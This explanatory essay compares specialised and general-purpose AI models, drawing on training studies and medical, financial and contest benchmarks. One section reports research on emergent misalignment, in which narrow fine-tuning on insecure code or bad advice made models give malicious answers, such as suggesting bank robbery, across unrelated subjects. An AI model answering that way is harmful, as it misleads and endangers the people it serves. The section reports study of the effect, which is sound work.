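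Drexler's 2015 design fits Sutton's argument better than one might expect. Sutton wanted researchers to build in only the means of discovering things, and Drexler's distilled AI was supposed to be a learner with almost no content. The conflict more likely comes at the next stage, where people divided engineering into specification generators, design generators and evaluators. Sutton would presumably expect a system that learned how to divide the work itself to eventually overtake Drexler's design.

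Sutton's argument rests on a historical pattern and depends on computing continuing to get cheaper. He also grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, so a company that needs a tool next year may still be right to use such knowledge. But his forecast did very well. OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared the year after he made it, achieved major gains mostly through a larger model, more data and longer training.

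### One foundation for many uses

By 2021 a single model could serve as the starting point for a whole field. The Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) named such models "foundation models".

The report describes AI research as becoming steadily more uniform, a process it calls homogenisation. Machine learning let people use the same learning algorithm for many applications, deep learning let them use the same network design, and foundation models let them use the same trained model. Nearly all the best language systems of 2021 were adaptations of a few models, such as Google's BERT.

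The report's other important idea is emergence, meaning that abilities arise from training without anyone designing them. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and at that size users could give the model a new task just by describing it in the prompt. Nobody had specifically trained GPT-3 to do this or expected that it would. Emergence makes it harder to build a narrow system, because developers cannot easily exclude an ability that nobody knows the model has.

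Homogenisation means that an improvement to a foundation model can improve every system built on it, but defects can spread in the same way. If the model has learned a wrong formula for wind loads, a bridge-design assistant built on it may have the same error, and so may the assistants that other firms use to check the design. A hundred separately trained specialist systems would also make mistakes, but they would be less likely to make the same one. The cost inequality does not account for this risk of shared errors either.

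Bommasani and colleagues also published a break-even estimate for energy instead of money. Training BERT takes a lot of energy once, and fine-tuning it for each task takes little. They estimated that BERT must be fine-tuned for about 80 tasks before this approach uses less total energy than training a new model from scratch for each task. The example is hypothetical, and they warned that some foundation models may never become more efficient than training separate models.

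"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" correctly predicted that a few broadly trained models would support a great many applications, and it was right about prompting. It put more weight on adaptation than turned out to be necessary. The paper rejected the name "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey that the model was unfinished, and expected people to use the foundation to build many task-specific models. Developers do that, but they also train the foundation into a single assistant and sell it for almost everything.

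### Drexler's case for many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler expected general capability to come from a collection of specialised AI services. He argued that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. Meeting new demands would require developing new services, and AI would increasingly automate that work until the whole collection could do anything a general AI could. Each product would still have a bounded job. A system that designs aircraft, for example, would not need to be able to develop other AI systems.

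Drexler also argued from the division of labour. People learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering separately, because each can be learned with little knowledge of the others. Merging the daily work of a chemist and an accountant would achieve very little. Drexler thought the same would hold for machines, and wrote that "Generality is a challenge, not a default." He expected diminishing returns from trying to make one system cover the full range of human knowledge. As evidence, he pointed to a Google translation system with a mixture-of-experts design. Its sub-networks all started with the same structure but came to specialise in different aspects of language during training.

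In 2015 he had wanted to restrict a system's knowledge to its specialty. In 2019 he still listed this among the available controls, but he no longer thought it was always necessary, because a system could have broad abilities and a narrow task. A good translator, for example, needs to know about sport, chemistry and human motives, but its job is only to turn one text into another.

OpenAI published its first GPT-2 paper a month after Drexler's report. Four years later, he reviewed his claims in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but by then a single technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that combining so many functions in one system would be needlessly complex, and he conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened this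 argument.

The weak point was probably the comparison with human professions. Chemistry and accountancy may share few facts, but a model that works from text in either field has to read, follow instructions and draw conclusions, and it can learn much of this from any subject. Human specialists have these skills before they start training, so it is easy to forget how much their professions have in common.

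Other parts of the forecast were more accurate. Language models with broad knowledge can be kept to a limited task, although Drexler called the methods for doing this "flawed". Developers also adapt general models to particular jobs through fine-tuning and prompts, so he concluded that "Generality facilitates specialization." *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* describes one way this could work. An AI agent built on a large general model sends it many similar requests. The developer can record these and use them to train a small specialist model, which then handles requests of that kind.

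Specialists can also survive alongside a generalist. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), AI agents competed in auctions for work on a set of financial tasks. One agent had access to all four tools, but it did not drive out the agents with fewer. Its instructions covered so many things that they became broad and cautious, and the specialists often outbid it. The market was small and simulated, so the result is limited evidence about real companies, but it shows that access to more tools doesn't guarantee an advantage.

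Belova and colleagues have revived the idea of many services by proposing "societies" of small models, each an expert in one domain. A light general-purpose model would break a question about a new drug into parts and send them to, say, a legal model and a biochemistry model. The researchers argue that today's language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, which already have formal structures to learn from, and that developers should build similar structures for other fields. They expect the society to approach the breadth of a general AI as it gains experts. That breadth would be compatible with saving energy, but it brings back the problem Drexler acknowledged in 2015, that narrow systems can do together what none can do alone.

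### The 2026 argument for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues consider human intelligence specialised and argue that generality is also the wrong goal for AI. They begin with the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method works best on every problem. They add that a system with limited energy can devote more to each task if it has fewer tasks. If it tried to learn infinitely many, the share for each would approach zero.

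This is a good objection to an AI that can do anything, but a much weaker one to an assistant that does law, medicine and engineering. The theorem concerns all possible problems, most of which have no pattern that anyone would care about, whereas the problems people bring to an assistant have a lot in common. Training one system on several tasks can therefore help when the tasks share a structure, as Goldfeder and colleagues accept. When they don't, the tasks may compete for the network's capacity and performance on them may get worse, which is called negative transfer. How often each happens is an empirical question.

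Their best example is AlphaFold, which greatly improved the prediction of protein structures through a design and training process devoted to that problem. They see no conflict with Sutton, because developers may need to know less about proteins as computing power grows, but can still gain by having the system work only on proteins. This seems right, so someone can accept all of *The Bitter Lesson* and still build narrow systems.

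Some proponents of specialised systems predict that an AI asked both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry will not match a specialist at the protein task, unless it develops specialised parts internally. This exception makes the prediction hard to test. If a general model did match the specialist, proponents could always say that part of it had specialised, as parts of mixture-of-experts models do by design. A model with specialised parts is still a general model to a customer, or to someone trying to keep an AI away from dangerous subjects.

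Goldfeder and colleagues published their argument only in February 2026, so most of it remains a forecast. AlphaFold's earlier success shows that specialisation can work very well, but not that it will win in most fields.

Proponents of "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" want developers to aim for a system that can learn to surpass people at any task people can do, and at useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Even if they are right, their proposal would do little for the people who wanted to confine AI, because such a system might specialise in bridges and then learn pharmacology within days.

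## Training experiments: how breadth of data affects narrow skill

Early evidence that broad training can help with narrow tasks came from GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word on 8 million web pages. Without further training, it could answer questions, summarise and translate, though much worse than systems built for those jobs. It also predicted Wikipedia articles better than models trained on Wikipedia, but its lead was smaller when those models had more training text. The results were measured in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. GPT-2 lowered the record from 39.1 to 18.3 on a collection with about 2 million words of training text, but only from 18.3 to 17.5 on a version with about 103 million.

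In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 by putting a few examples of each task in the prompt. It answered 71.2% of questions in a trivia test, against 50.1% for a smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer such questions from memory. On a set of language-understanding tests it scored 71.8, while the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0, and it did no better than chance at telling whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's successes can't be attributed to breadth alone, because it was also far larger than GPT-2. To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers have to vary the training data and keep everything else the same.

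### A skill that networks learned only alongside simpler ones

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, did this with an artificial task based on parity. The parity of a string of ones and zeros is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. For example, the parity of 1011 is 1 because it contains three ones.

Each input in their main experiment had 64 of these digits and four switches. Each switch stood for a simple task with its own four positions among the 64. When only switch A was on, the right answer was the parity of A's four digits. The network had to learn A's positions from inputs and correct answers alone.

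When several switches are on, the answer is the parity of all their digits together. Suppose A's digits are 1011 and B's are 1100. Together they contain five ones, so the answer is 1. A alone gives 1 and B alone gives 0. A shortcut is to take the parity of these two simple answers, which is also 1. The composite task in the experiment had all four switches on, so its answer depended on 16 digits or, by the shortcut, on four simple answers.

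Without the shortcut, the composite task is extremely hard. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four. Getting close doesn't help either, because a network that uses 15 of the right 16 digits still does no better than chance.

The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite, so only a fifth of the samples came from the composite task. Of these networks, 27 learned the composite within 2 billion samples, typically in the first 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite alone learned it within 2 billion samples.

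Michaud and colleagues suggest that these networks compute the simple parities in one layer and combine them in the next, so they never have to learn a 16-digit parity directly. Networks with only one hidden layer are less able to do this. They learned much more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. But they still did better when trained on the mixture than on the composite alone, so some of the benefit must have another source.

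The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how often real skills behave like this. They point out that self-driving cars, for example, do not need training on a broad collection of text.

The simple tasks were also the exact components of the composite one, and the experiment gives no reason to think that unrelated tasks would have helped. By analogy, a bridge-design model might need training in arithmetic, mechanics and reading drawings, but not in Roman law. That would fit Drexler's 2015 plan, which included general exercises in learning before the specialty. However, his engineers would have to know which exercises to include. Michaud and colleagues knew which simple tasks were needed because they had invented the composite one. Nobody has a complete list of the skills needed for bridge design, and the easiest way to cover the unknown ones is to train on everything.

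### What computer code adds to other skills

Computer code is among the best-studied kinds of training data for real language models, because developers often include it even in models that aren't meant for programming. According to *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024), Fu and Khot speculated in 2022 that code was partly responsible for the better reasoning of later models in the GPT-3 series. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) then reported that a model trained partly on code did better on most reasoning tasks than a text-only model five times its size.

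In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six small models on 200 billion tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), with between 0% and 100% code and ordinary text for the rest. The model with 25% code scored 3.4% higher than the text-only model on reasoning in ordinary language. Reasoning held up until code reached about 75%, but the code-only model scored 18.3% lower than the text-only one. General knowledge fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4% with 25% code and by 86% with code alone.

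The order of training also mattered. A model that spent the first half of its training on code and the second half mostly on text beat a text-only model by 8.8% on reasoning. As in the parity result, training on one kind of material apparently made a different kind easier to learn.

On coding tests, though, the code-only model scored highest of the six, 2.6 times as high as the model trained on 25% code. If a developer wants one narrow skill and has a fixed training budget, training on other text uses up budget that could have gone to that skill. A customer might still find the code-only model frustrating, because people describe the programs they want in ordinary language and expect the assistant to understand everyday terms such as "invoice".

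Code is also unusually plentiful. *Scaling Laws for Code: A More Data-Hungry Regime* (2025) found that ordinary text can help a code model when resources are scarce, but that pure code works better for larger models or when code is plentiful. The study tested only two mixtures, so it could not identify the best one. *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters* (2025) compared two ways to train on 128 billion tokens: repeating the same 64 billion tokens of one programming language, or adding 64 billion tokens of another. Adding a second language significantly improved results for most languages with little available code.

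Both results fit the GPT-2 figures for Wikipedia, where broad training helped most when the specialist model had little training data. Broad data seems to partly substitute for text in the field itself, so it would help more with a subject that has little text, such as bridges, than with Python.

Later work has complicated the claim that code improves reasoning. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models on a collection of about 10 trillion tokens, then trained others without the code or without the mathematics, replacing the removed data with more of the rest. They counted only standalone programs as code, with comments and explanations removed. Including this code lowered scores on mathematics tests by 14.38% overall, with the largest drops on hard problems and little effect on simpler ones.

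Zhao and colleagues think that earlier studies attributed to code some of the benefit of documents that mix code with written explanations, such as a notebook that works through a physics calculation. They kept these documents in the training data when they removed the pure code. Their explanation is plausible, but they also trained their models on far more text than the earlier studies did, which could account for part of the difference in results.

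Including mathematics also had mixed effects. It raised scores in competitive programming by up to 37.11% but lowered scores on reasoning about code by up to 17.30%. Even closely related subjects can therefore compete for a model's capacity. The kind of mathematics also mattered. When the researchers used more texts with multi-step reasoning, without increasing the total amount of mathematics, the model improved on hard mathematics problems and lost only about 1% on coding.

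In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared 52 existing models and estimated how quickly scores on 11 tests improve as a model gets more of each kind of text. Mathematics was associated with faster improvement at coding, even more strongly than code itself was. Books and encyclopedia articles were associated with slower improvement.

Such comparisons can mislead, because models with more mathematics in their training data may differ in other ways. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as associations. But they also trained new models on the mixtures they expected to be best and worst, and the rankings matched their predictions. They grouped all code into a single category, which may explain some of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues. Neither study suggests that a coding model benefits equally from every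 subject.

Varied training data can be unhelpful even when all of it is code. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) compared fine-tuning on programs of similar complexity with fine-tuning on a mixture of all complexity levels. In 83% of its experiments, some restricted range of complexity improved reasoning more than the mixture did. A developer would still have to find the right range, since the gains varied a lot between models and tests.

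### Whether training on mathematics carries over

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models. They found that for most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields.

To find out why, they trained two versions of one pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on mathematics problems. One version was trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. The other was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table shows average scores on four tests of each kind.

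| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks with little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Rewards for right answers | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Almost all of the imitating model's apparent gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, where its score rose from 10.7 to 68.6. Its coding score fell from 29.7 to 21.9, and its score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3. The rewarded model improved at planning and coding and followed instructions about as well as before. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and word choice much less than imitation did, which probably helped it keep its other skills.

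Training on the same mathematics problems can therefore improve or damage a model's other abilities, depending on the training method. The damage isn't a useful form of domain restriction, because the model trained by imitation got worse at following instructions, which a mathematics tool needs to do, while getting better at graduate-level science questions outside the tool's purpose.

Both versions also started from a model with broad pretraining, so the gains in planning and coding may have come from existing skills that the new training made easier to use. A model pretrained only on mathematics might not have improved in the same way.

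### Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour everywhere

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects absent from the new examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Training on matched control examples did not have this effect.

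Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, with separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car-maintenance advice was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Rewarding o3-mini for wrong answers also caused misalignment in many fields.

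*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) repeated the procedure on Llama-3.3-70B with risky financial advice, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and found a pattern they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original model caused misalignment, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. On this account, the model learned to represent malicious characters in pretraining, and the fine-tuning then led it to answer as one of them on many subjects.

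Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this account because they found that the misalignment spreads unevenly. They measured how close each of 822 prompts was to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, prompts closer to the examples drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged -0.73, where -1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. But they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of each network that gave the best result, so predictions for a single prompt would probably be less accurate.

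The format of the examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues changed the format but kept the content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that misalignment was broad but uneven, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear.

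Researchers have reversed the change, but they disagree about how easily it can be done. The OpenAI team needed only 200 good examples after the training on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw one model recover within 40 examples and then resist a second round of bad training. They later noticed that their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

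Most of these experiments used deliberately wrong answers. When the OpenAI team fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. A bridge firm that fine-tunes a general model on its old calculations, including a few honest mistakes, therefore has little reason to expect a malicious assistant. But the training could still change answers on other subjects, so testing the assistant only on bridge problems could miss a serious fault.

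### Whether breadth is necessary or merely convenient

To show that breadth is necessary, researchers would have to show that narrow training fails no matter how much of it a model gets. The parity experiment comes closest, but some networks trained only on the composite task might have learned it with more than 2 billion samples. The pretraining studies of code and mathematics mostly measure the effect of replacing one kind of text with another, so if scores fall when code is removed, the code may have been useful or the replacement text may have been worse. The fine-tuning studies can't settle the question either, because every model in them had already been pretrained on broad data.

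None of these researchers trained the model that the early safety proposals needed, which would have knowledge of one field, its prerequisites and little else, but be trained with as much computing power as a leading general model. The code-only model of Aryabumi and colleagues is the nearest example, and it had the best coding results. But it was tiny by current standards, and its coding tests covered only short functions.

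The evidence so far suggests that broad training data is helpful but mostly not essential when a field has plenty of its own material and its tasks are easy to specify. It is harder to do without when material is scarce or when nobody can list the skills a task depends on, and bridge design has both problems to some degree.

A more direct test would need two large pretraining runs with equal computing power, one on a library chosen by engineers and the other on the same library plus general text. Researchers would then give both models unfamiliar bridge problems. If the library model did as well, general text would be unnecessary for that job. If it did worse, researchers would still have to find out whether it needed general text or just a few subjects the engineers had forgotten.

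## Comparisons of specialist and general-purpose models

A hospital that wants AI for its doctors has to choose between finished products, because it can't choose the mix of data they are trained on. The obvious way to compare the products is to give them all the same test. The results can show which product is better but seldom why, because the products usually differ in size, age and price as well as in how specialized they are.

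### Finance and medicine around 2023

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model for finance. Bloomberg assembled about 363 billion tokens of financial text and about 345 billion tokens of general text for it, so nearly half the data was general. The model beat open general models of similar size on financial tasks.

Li, Chan and colleagues compared BloombergGPT's published scores with GPT-4's in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 scored about 76% and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people and organisations in financial agreements, but a far simpler program trained only for that task beat both.

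Google fine-tuned its PaLM 2 model on medical questions to make Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) then reported that GPT-4 scored 90.2% without any medical fine-tuning. The researchers used a prompting method that works for any subject. For each question, they added similar practice questions to the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 had written for them. They then asked the new question several times with the answer choices in different orders and took the most frequent answer.

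GPT-4 scored higher on exams than Google's medical model, but Google had fine-tuned a different base model, so the result doesn't show that medical fine-tuning was useless. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) makes a fairer comparison between open medical models and general Llama 2 models of the same size. The medical models did better on every clinical reasoning test, although GPT-4 outscored both groups. GPT-4 was far behind specialised systems on some routine tasks. For example, it scored 71.3 at finding disease names in text, while the highest known score, from a specialised system, was 90.0.

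*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models with only 345 million parameters, pretrained on clinical notes and fine-tuned for a task, substantially outperformed much larger general models that were only given examples in a prompt. Hospitals with a repetitive task and some labelled records therefore had good reason to train their own model, though GPT-4 was probably a better choice for answering varied questions.

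### Programming and mathematics contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) makes an unusually direct comparison because OpenAI built both the specialist and the generalist. OpenAI made the specialist, o1-ioi, by training its general o1 model further on programming and adding a procedure that people designed for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. The procedure grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. With this method, o1-ioi scored 213 points, close to the median human contestant. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

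OpenAI's later general model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems within the limit of 50 submissions, without the hand-designed grouping and ranking. OpenAI still generated many programs, but selected among them by a simpler rule. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, for example by writing a slow but obviously correct program and comparing its outputs with a faster program's.

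On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, OpenAI's general model o1 had an estimated rating of 1,673, its specialised version o1-ioi 2,214, and the later general model o3 2,724. Specialising added 541 points to o1's rating, but within months OpenAI had improved its general model by more than that. Sutton described this pattern in *The Bitter Lesson*, though o3 is an imperfect example of a generalist because its training also included a lot of programming.

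Google DeepMind's entries for the International Mathematical Olympiad changed in a similar way. In 2024 the company used AlphaProof, which writes proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, which solves only geometry problems. Together they solved four of the six problems and earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took three days to solve one of them.

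At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Deep Think, an advanced version of Google's general-purpose Gemini model, solved five problems for 35 points, a gold-medal score. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. An experimental OpenAI reasoning model earned the same score. These scores aren't strictly comparable with those from 2024 because the problems were different. Google had also given Deep Think a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems.

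AlphaProof had one safety advantage, since it is the kind of proof-writing system that Yudkowsky had thought easier to contain. A computer can check its Lean proofs line by line, whereas people had to grade the proofs that general models wrote in ordinary prose in 2025. But general models can also learn to write Lean, so a customer who wants checkable proofs doesn't need a system that only writes proofs.

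### Newer tests in science and medicine

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. Each question comes with laboratory evidence, such as a spectrum or a microscope image, and the researchers removed or rewrote questions that could be answered from the text alone. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest at 54.9%, while the best specialist scored 29.0%.

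All four specialists belong to one family, Intern-S, because few other scientific models can process the images. The result is therefore weak evidence about scientific models in general. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes some of the general models, although none of those came first. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of differences in size and training.

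The models' mistakes suggest why scientific training might not have helped much. The most common cause was reading an image imprecisely, which led to about a third of a typical model's errors. Another fifth came from relying on familiar knowledge when the evidence supported a different answer. Training on more chemistry papers won't necessarily make a model better at reading graphs, and it might make the model more likely to rely on familiar knowledge instead of the evidence.

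Tests of medical models have given mixed results. *BRIDGE* (2025) compared 95 models on text from real clinical practice and found no overall advantage for medical models. The best medical model, Google's MedGemma-27B, came 14th, ahead of several larger general models. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model. MedGemma was particularly good at classifying specific disorders but weaker at open-ended work such as writing a management plan.

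Comparing a specialist model with the general model it came from largely controls for size. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with UltraMedical, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical text. The first task was to choose the correct definition of a medical term in a patient's notes. The general model scored 76.1% and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

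The second task was to decide whether a word was medical jargon, and the general model scored 58.8% against UltraMedical's 53.1%. On 368 items only UltraMedical was wrong, and in 367 of those it had labelled an ordinary term as jargon. Its confidence was also higher than its accuracy justified. Guessing would score 50%, so neither model did well, and a different medical version might have done better. But the experiment shows that fine-tuning on a subject can make a model worse at recognising where that subject ends, which is a drawback in an assistant that has to keep to one field.

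*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) made similar comparisons for models that interpret medical images. It tested 18 models on 12 datasets, matching specialists with general models of comparable size from related families. Without further adaptation, the specialists had some advantage, mainly on the kinds of image they were trained on. After light adaptation, such as training only a small classifier on top of an unchanged network, the general models often matched or beat the specialists. On unfamiliar kinds of image, they often did so even when the specialists were adapted in the same way.

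A hospital that can do this small amount of extra training may therefore gain little from choosing a model pretrained on medicine. A general-purpose model adapted this way would still have broad knowledge, so the finding gives less reason to expect customers to demand models with narrow knowledge.

### The dispute over clinical assistants

Several companies sell AI assistants designed for doctors. They present these products as safer than general models that invent facts, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), an article on the medical news site STAT. OpenEvidence, the best known, uses the medical literature to answer questions and cites its sources. In 2026 two groups of researchers compared it with leading general models on real questions from clinicians and reached opposite conclusions.

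The first study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), came from a group at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. It originally used 1,000 questions from two public tests, MedQA and HealthBench, to compare two clinical tools with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The clinical tools were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which is made by the publisher of a widely used medical reference. The general models scored higher.

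*Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies, records serious objections to this version. OpenAI had developed HealthBench, one of its models graded the answers, and another was among the top scorers. The general models might also have seen the public questions during training. The researchers had used the clinical products through a web browser but the general models through a programming interface, which can affect the length and form of the answers.

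In response, the NYU group replaced the single AI grader with a panel of three and added 100 questions that clinicians had asked a GPT system at the hospital. Twelve physicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 1 to 4, Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical products. The two groups did not differ significantly in harmful content or invented facts. *Nature Medicine* published the revised study in June 2026 as *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*.

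The second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used a survey that OpenEvidence emailed to 12,000 US physicians later that month. The 149 who completed it compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, again without knowing which system had written each answer. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 -1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro -2.1 and GPT-5.5 -21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness and ease of checking, and had its largest lead, +38.8, on the quality of sources.

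Physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, so they saw no difference in about 40%.

| | Study favouring general models | Study favouring OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100, from clinicians using a GPT system at NYU Langone | 620, from physicians using OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians, with no known matching by specialty | 149 physicians in 36 states, matched by specialty |
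| Method | Scored each answer separately | Chose between two answers |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Authors' employers | Mainly NYU Langone | Several universities and hospitals, none of them OpenEvidence |
| OpenEvidence's part | Product tested through its website | Helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians |

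Each set of questions came from users of one of the competing kinds of product, and clinicians may ask each kind different questions. Doctors might go to OpenEvidence for a drug dose but prefer a general model for help with a puzzling patient. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher who took no part in the NYU study, described this habit to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*.

But the source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement. Feng and colleagues also had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, by 14.1 points. The NYU group used questions from the same collection, with AI models as graders, and found general models ahead. Part of the disagreement must therefore come from how the answers were graded or which versions of the products were tested.

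The general models' higher ratings may owe more to style than to bias in the AI graders. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak that overall ratings favour general models because those models write more fluently and conversationally. When Feng and colleagues had the three general models grade the same pairs of answers, GPT-5.5 did rate its own answers far more highly than the physicians did. But the AI graders generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, and the NYU group's own physicians had also favoured the general models.

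Answer length also influenced the ratings. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and its accuracy deficit disappeared when its answer was the longer one. OpenEvidence's lead was more robust, since it was still ahead by 17.2 points on accuracy when its answer was shorter. It also led among physicians without an OpenEvidence account, so familiarity is an unlikely explanation. A larger concern is that only 1.2% of the physicians who received the survey completed it.

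Both studies have led to questions about conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence demanded that *Nature Medicine* retract the NYU paper and apologise. The company said it had refused the researchers' request for access to its system to power a competing product. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told Spichak that the group stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate criticised the small sample and the lack of a clinical reference standard. The NYU group published its grading rules and some sample questions, but not the full set, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

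OpenEvidence had an obvious interest in the second study, but the researchers wrote the analysis plan in advance, analysed the results without knowing which system was which, and released all the questions, answers and ratings. Employment is not a reliable guide to anyone's motives here, because the critics' own employer, the hospital system NYU Langone Health, is building OpenEvidence into its patient records, according to a press release from the two organisations.

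Other tests have not settled the question. NOHARM, a benchmark from researchers at Stanford and Harvard, counts recommendations that could harm patients. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported that in its first version even the best of 31 models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases. Fortune (2026) reported that Doximity Ask, another assistant for doctors, came first in the July 2026 version, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Doximity's head of medical AI announced the same result in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026). But AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) claims first place for a third medical product. The companies may be using different measures, but each claimed winner is a specialised product.

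OpenEvidence (2026) said that the NOHARM benchmarks should be "taken with a grain of salt" and pointed to a different part of the project, in which physicians who could use any resource consulted OpenEvidence for 22.3% of their responses and all other outside chatbots for 19.8%. This shows that physicians like the product, but not that it gives better answers.

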